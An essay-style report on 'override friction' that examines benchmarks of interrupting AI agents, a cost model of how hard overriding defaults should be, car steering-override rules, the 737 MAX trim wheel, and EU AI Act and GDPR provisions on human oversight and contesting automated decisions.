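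The benchmark also measures how many more steps and how much more text an agent needs after an interruption. But the simulated user always knows that something needs changing and sends a clear message at the chosen moment, so the benchmark doesn't cover users who overlook a mistake, have to search for the stop button or decide that a correction is too much trouble. Of the factors that affect the correction rate, it mostly tests whether an override works once somebody has made it.

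*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) interrupts models while they are still reasoning, by cutting their time short or changing the problem. Models that perform well without interruptions don't necessarily handle them well. This test, too, measures the model's response but not the person's effort.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests six ways a chatbot's answers can support people's control over their own decisions, such as by not manipulating their values. AI models simulate the users and grade the answers. A chatbot could score well even if its company hid the setting that stops it from using someone's private data.

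Other work assesses what companies and designers provide. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) collects information on 30 widely used agents, with one category for autonomy and control. According to the index's *Further Details*, its researchers relied on public information and did no experimental testing, so the index could record that an agent has a stop button, but not whether people find it in time.

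Research on contesting decisions has a similar gap. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) proposes a scale that combines more than 20 criteria into one measure, so a system could score well overall despite an appeal process that ill people can't manage. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that researchers have paid more attention to "recourse" than to contesting decisions. Recourse helps people who accept a decision as correct to get a different one. A rejected loan applicant might learn that she needs a higher income, which doesn't help if the lender has recorded her income incorrectly.

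*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of the problems people have with AI agents, contains the closest proposal to a measure of override friction. It recommends measuring how often users have to intervene, how much time and effort they need to recover from errors, how easily they can edit a plan and whether they can undo changes. These measures would cover much of the burden of correcting errors that users have noticed. They would still need to be combined with seeded errors or audits, because users spend no time correcting mistakes they never notice.

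InterruptBench would be a practical starting point, since it already has tasks with known answers. Researchers could replace the simulated users with real people, give each person a goal and let the agent make a mistake in half of the tasks. They could then record who noticed the mistake, how long they took to intervene and whether the agent did what the person wanted. The tasks without mistakes would show how often people interrupted an agent that was working correctly.

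## How easy overriding should be

Measuring override friction doesn't settle how much of it there should be. Less friction lets people correct more misaligned defaults, but it also lets them override more sound ones by mistake. The best level is the one with the lowest total cost:

total cost = losses from misaligned defaults left standing + effort spent overriding + harm from mistaken overrides

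### Adding 900 sound defaults

In the earlier example, all 100 defaults were misaligned and caused losses spread evenly between 0 and 10 dollars. Zero friction was best because people then corrected every default without effort.

The example also includes 900 sound defaults. People wrongly expect to gain between 0 and 2 dollars by overriding each one, with the expected gains again spread evenly. They override when the expected gain exceeds the friction, and each of these overrides does 4 dollars of harm.

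| Friction per override | Misaligned defaults corrected | Sound defaults overridden | Losses left standing | Effort spent | Harm from mistaken overrides | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 100 | 900 | $0 | $0 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| $1 | 90 | 450 | $5 | $540 | $1,800 | $2,345 |
| $2 | 80 | 0 | $20 | $160 | $0 | $180 |
| $5 | 50 | 0 | $125 | $250 | $0 | $375 |

At a friction of $2, nobody finds it worth overriding a sound default, but people still correct 80 of the 100 misaligned ones. More friction only adds to the cost. Too little friction is much worse than too much here, since a friction of $1.90 costs $437 in total, while $2.10 costs $188.

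Friction works so well in this example because people expect to gain little from overriding sound defaults. Suppose they instead expected to gain up to $10, as much as they really gain from overriding misaligned ones. A friction of $2 would then deter a fifth of both kinds of override, and everyone who still overrode would pay the $2. The total cost would rise from $3,600 to $4,500. Any friction below about $6.70 would be worse than none, and the cheapest option would be to block overrides altogether, which would cost $500. A designer who wants to add friction therefore needs to know whether mistaken people care less about overriding than people with good reasons do.

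Another option is to help people recognise sound defaults. In the original example, an explanation that took no effort to read would work better than a friction of $2 if it prevented more than 95% of the mistakes. The threshold is this high because there are nine sound defaults for every misaligned one.

A question that only mistaken people find difficult would be better still. If it took everyone else 10 cents' worth of effort and stopped all the mistaken overrides, the total cost would be about $10. Claude Code requires users to name the branch an agent would overwrite, which is an attempt at this kind of friction.

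### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that people notice every misaligned default. As before, if they noticed only a random half, the unnoticed defaults would cost $250 at any level of friction.

It also assumes that overriding takes everybody the same effort. Suppose a tenth of the people are ill, and a form that takes others $2 worth of effort takes them $10 worth. They would correct no defaults and lose an average of $5 per misaligned default, compared with $1.80 for everyone else.

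The example also leaves out who receives the money that people lose. If the losses are subscription fees, the company earns $20 from uncorrected defaults at a friction of $2 and $500 at a friction of $10. Its best level of friction is then five times as high as its customers'. Even if the company intended no harm, it would tend to choose the most difficult cancellation page if it tested several and kept whichever brought in the most revenue.

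### Grounds for more or less friction

A mistaken override does less damage if the person can undo it. If each one did only 10 cents of harm, zero friction would cost $90 in the example, half as much as a friction of $2. At 20 cents, the two would cost the same. An undo button can therefore make deliberate friction unnecessary. When only one of the two choices is reversible, the friction should go on the irreversible one. For example, an email assistant that is about to delete messages permanently should be easy to refuse, while a request to empty a retirement account might warrant a day's delay.

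Harm to other people can also justify friction, because someone deciding whether to override may not take it into account. Xcel locked its customers' thermostats to protect the grid. A fee can discourage the same overrides with less waste. In the numerical example, a $2 fee would have the same effect on people's choices as $2 worth of effort, but somebody would receive the money, so the total cost would be $20 instead of $180. Demand response programmes do something similar when they withhold a reward. But a fee is harder on poor people, and a company profits from setting bad defaults if it keeps the fees.

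Urgency is a reason for less friction. A waiting period does little harm if nothing important happens in the meantime, but four patients in the Philadelphia hard-stop trial received treatment late or not at all. A driver may have only a second to take back control of a car.

Finally, friction makes more sense when the system's designers know something that the person overriding it doesn't. A doctor may not know that two drugs interact, but a woman adjusting her thermostat knows better than its designers whether she is cold. Often each side knows part of what matters. A pharmacist may know more about the interaction and the doctor more about the patient, so a call between them can improve the decision as well as slow it down, while a 30-second delay gives the doctor no new information. However, an insurer may know more than patients about the coverage rules and still have a financial reason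 to apply them wrongly.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Designers usually try to remove friction, but Chen and Schmidt (2024) argue in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* that some friction helps people. A waiting period can prevent an impulsive purchase, and a dialog box can interrupt something a person does out of habit. They ran no experiment, and they warn that no single kind of friction suits every situation.

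Deliberate friction can make it harder either to override a system or to go along with it. A hard stop on a drug order makes overriding harder. "Cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they decide, often make going along harder, so they can make overriding more likely without making it any easier.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

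| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Made to think first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Agreement that "the system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The friction made people less likely to follow bad advice, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. It also didn't noticeably improve their overall results. The averages imply that, in 100 meals, people who had to think first got about five more right when the AI was wrong and about four fewer when it was correct. The second number is uncertain because the overall difference between the designs was not statistically significant. If it is roughly accurate, the friction caused nearly as many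 mistaken overrides as corrections. That could still be worthwhile if following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

People found the friction annoying, or at least found the system more complex. Those who liked and trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that picks the design its users say they prefer might therefore get one that leads them to accept more errors.

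Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited from having to think first. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work gave a fully correct answer 11% of the time if they had to think first and 2% if they didn't. For other people, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking out the right ingredient, so the evidence that they benefited unequally is mixed.

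The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether people would still stop and think at their hundredth delay. The effect of the hard stop in Philadelphia weakened within months. Adding more friction to compensate could backfire. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people, make them perform worse and reduce their trust.

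### Fifty newtons at the steering wheel

Regulators have set a numerical limit on override friction in cars. Regulation 79 on steering equipment, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers emergency steering functions, which steer a car to avoid a collision. The effort a driver needs to override one "shall not exceed 50 N", roughly the force needed to hold up a 5 kg weight. The same limit applies to systems that keep a car in its lane.

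Testers can check such a limit by measuring the force. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments* describes a proposal to let them use a sensor inside the car or an external device, such as a robot that turns the wheel.

An override can also be too easy. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) allows an automated lane-keeping system to control a car for long periods without driver input. If the slightest touch switched off the system, a driver who bumped the wheel with a knee could be in charge without realising it. The regulation therefore requires a steering input to exceed a threshold of force and duration before it overrides the system. The 50-newton cap applies to a different system, but a single system could have both a maximum and a minimum.

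A low steering force doesn't help a driver who isn't watching the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers newer assistance systems that control both steering and speed while the driver supervises. Drivers must be able to intervene at any time, for example by braking or steering. The regulation also notes that drivers are likely to supervise a system less as it gets better. The car therefore has to check that their hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. It warns drivers who seem disengaged and eventually stops if they don't respond. These checks can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

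The combination of a steering limit and attention checks is a good model for other systems. The limit makes it easy for the driver to act on a problem, and the checks make the driver more likely to notice one. Coding agents make it easy for the user to refuse a command, but nothing checks whether the user has understood it.

### The 737 MAX trim wheel

A pilot can have an override available and still not be strong enough to use it. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the stabilizer, but they then had to move the stabilizer back by hand, using a wheel next to their seats.

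The crew of the second plane, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, did cut the power. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the first officer then tried to adjust the stabilizer by hand and said it wasn't working. The plane was flying very fast, and at high speed the air pushing on the tail can make the wheel extremely hard to turn. The crew seem to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

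On the 737 MAX, the manual trim wheel could become harder to turn as the stabilizer moved further from its correct position, so the override was hardest to use when the pilots needed it most. A test in ordinary flight would not have revealed this. A limit on the force needed to use an override should therefore apply in the worst conditions in which someone is likely to need it.

Boeing fixed the problem mainly by limiting what MCAS could do. The redesigned software compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a problem, and can't push the nose down further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column. Designers of AI agents could do something similar. If an agent can move files to a recoverable folder but can't delete them, its user needs much less skill and speed to correct a mistake.

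### What Article 14 and Article 22 require

European law requires some AI systems to allow overrides but doesn't specify how easy they must be. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including AI that helps public authorities decide who receives welfare benefits. It requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely with a button or something similar. They must also be able to interpret its output and remain aware that they might rely on it too much.

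All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The article sets no limit on the steps, time or force an override may require, and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Its one numerical requirement is that at least two qualified people separately confirm an identification by certain remote biometric systems before anyone acts on it, which adds friction to accepting an output. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

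These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as the welfare example, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

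Article 14 is about the people who operate a system, while Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the person affected by a decision. Article 22 generally bans decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exemption must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

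Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't limit how much effort it takes to contest an automated decision. The nearest thing to a limit is in Article 12, which requires organisations to make it easier for people to use their rights, usually without charge, and to respond within a month, or three months for complicated requests. An organisation could meet that deadline and still expect an applicant to spend days gathering documents. A human reviewer could also approve the original decision without examining it properly, much as users approve an agent's commands.

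The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, says the proposal would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objects. An early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

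The Council agreed its position on the wider package in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 remained in force.

### Ceilings, parity and correction rates

A more precise law could set a maximum level of friction, require overriding to be as easy as accepting, or require people to correct a minimum share of errors.

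| Rule | What inspectors would measure | Where it suits best | How a company could comply without helping users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling | Time, steps or force needed to override | Emergencies and physical controls | Move the difficulty to a step that doesn't count |
| Parity | Effort of overriding compared with accepting | Subscriptions and permissions | Make accepting harder too |
| Minimum correction rate | Share of planted or audited errors that people correct | Errors that are easy to miss | Encourage people to override everything |

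An upper limit on override friction is the easiest rule to test, but the right limit differs between systems. Fifty newtons makes sense for a steering wheel because drivers have similar strength and face similar emergencies. No single time limit would suit both a stop button and an insurance appeal. An upper limit also lets companies make overriding too easy, unless it comes with a minimum like the one for automated lane keeping.

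A parity rule requires overriding to be as easy as accepting. Cancellation laws often use parity because it avoids the need to choose a numerical limit. It works less well when accepting takes no effort. Employees do nothing to join a savings plan with automatic enrolment, so strict parity would require leaving to be effortless too. Parity also wouldn't help users catch dangerous commands at permission prompts, where "Yes" and "No" already take the same effort.

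A minimum correction rate covers everything that stops people from correcting errors, including failure to notice them. But it could do harm if regulators ignored mistaken overrides. In the example with 900 sound defaults, a required correction rate of 90% would force the company to cut friction from $2 to $1, which would raise the total cost from $180 to $2,345. Regulators should therefore pair any minimum correction rate with a maximum rate of mistaken overrides.

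Requiring a minimum correction rate could penalise companies for improving their systems. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and users correct 80 of them. The company then prevents 90 of the errors, including most of the obvious ones, and users correct four of the remaining ten. The number of uncorrected errors falls from 20 to six, but the correction rate falls from 80% to 40%. Regulators could avoid this by instead limiting the number of serious uncorrected errors per 1,000 decisions. They could still use the correction rate to find out whether few errors go uncorrected because users are catching them or because the system is making fewer.

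Different parts of the same system may need different rules. For a coding agent, a ceiling would suit the stop button, which should work with one action and within a second or two. Parity would suit permissions, so that withdrawing access takes no more effort than granting it. Tests with planted errors would suit dangerous commands, which users often fail to recognise. If users missed most of the planted errors, the company would have to block dangerous commands another way, even if the "No" button was easy to press.

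### Who should set the limits

Companies know the most about their own systems and can run the experiments that show how friction affects corrections. But they shouldn't set the limits alone if they profit from uncorrected defaults. Governments agree on rules for cars through the UN, and a manufacturer must get a vehicle type approved under them. The technical standards that the EU is waiting for could do something similar for Article 14 by specifying how to test an override and what result is good enough.

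Experts can estimate how many bleeds a hard stop prevents and how many treatments it delays. But the acceptable number of delays for each bleed prevented depends partly on values, and patients should have a say because they bear the consequences. The same is true of insurance appeals, but the people most affected by the paperwork are often too ill to take part in a public consultation, so regulators would have to seek them out.

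When an override affects only the person making it, she could choose the friction herself. Someone who regrets impulsive purchases could tell a shopping agent to wait a day before buying anything over $100, and make that rule hard to cancel in the moment. Someone else could choose no delay. Most people would probably never change the setting, though, so it would still need a good default.
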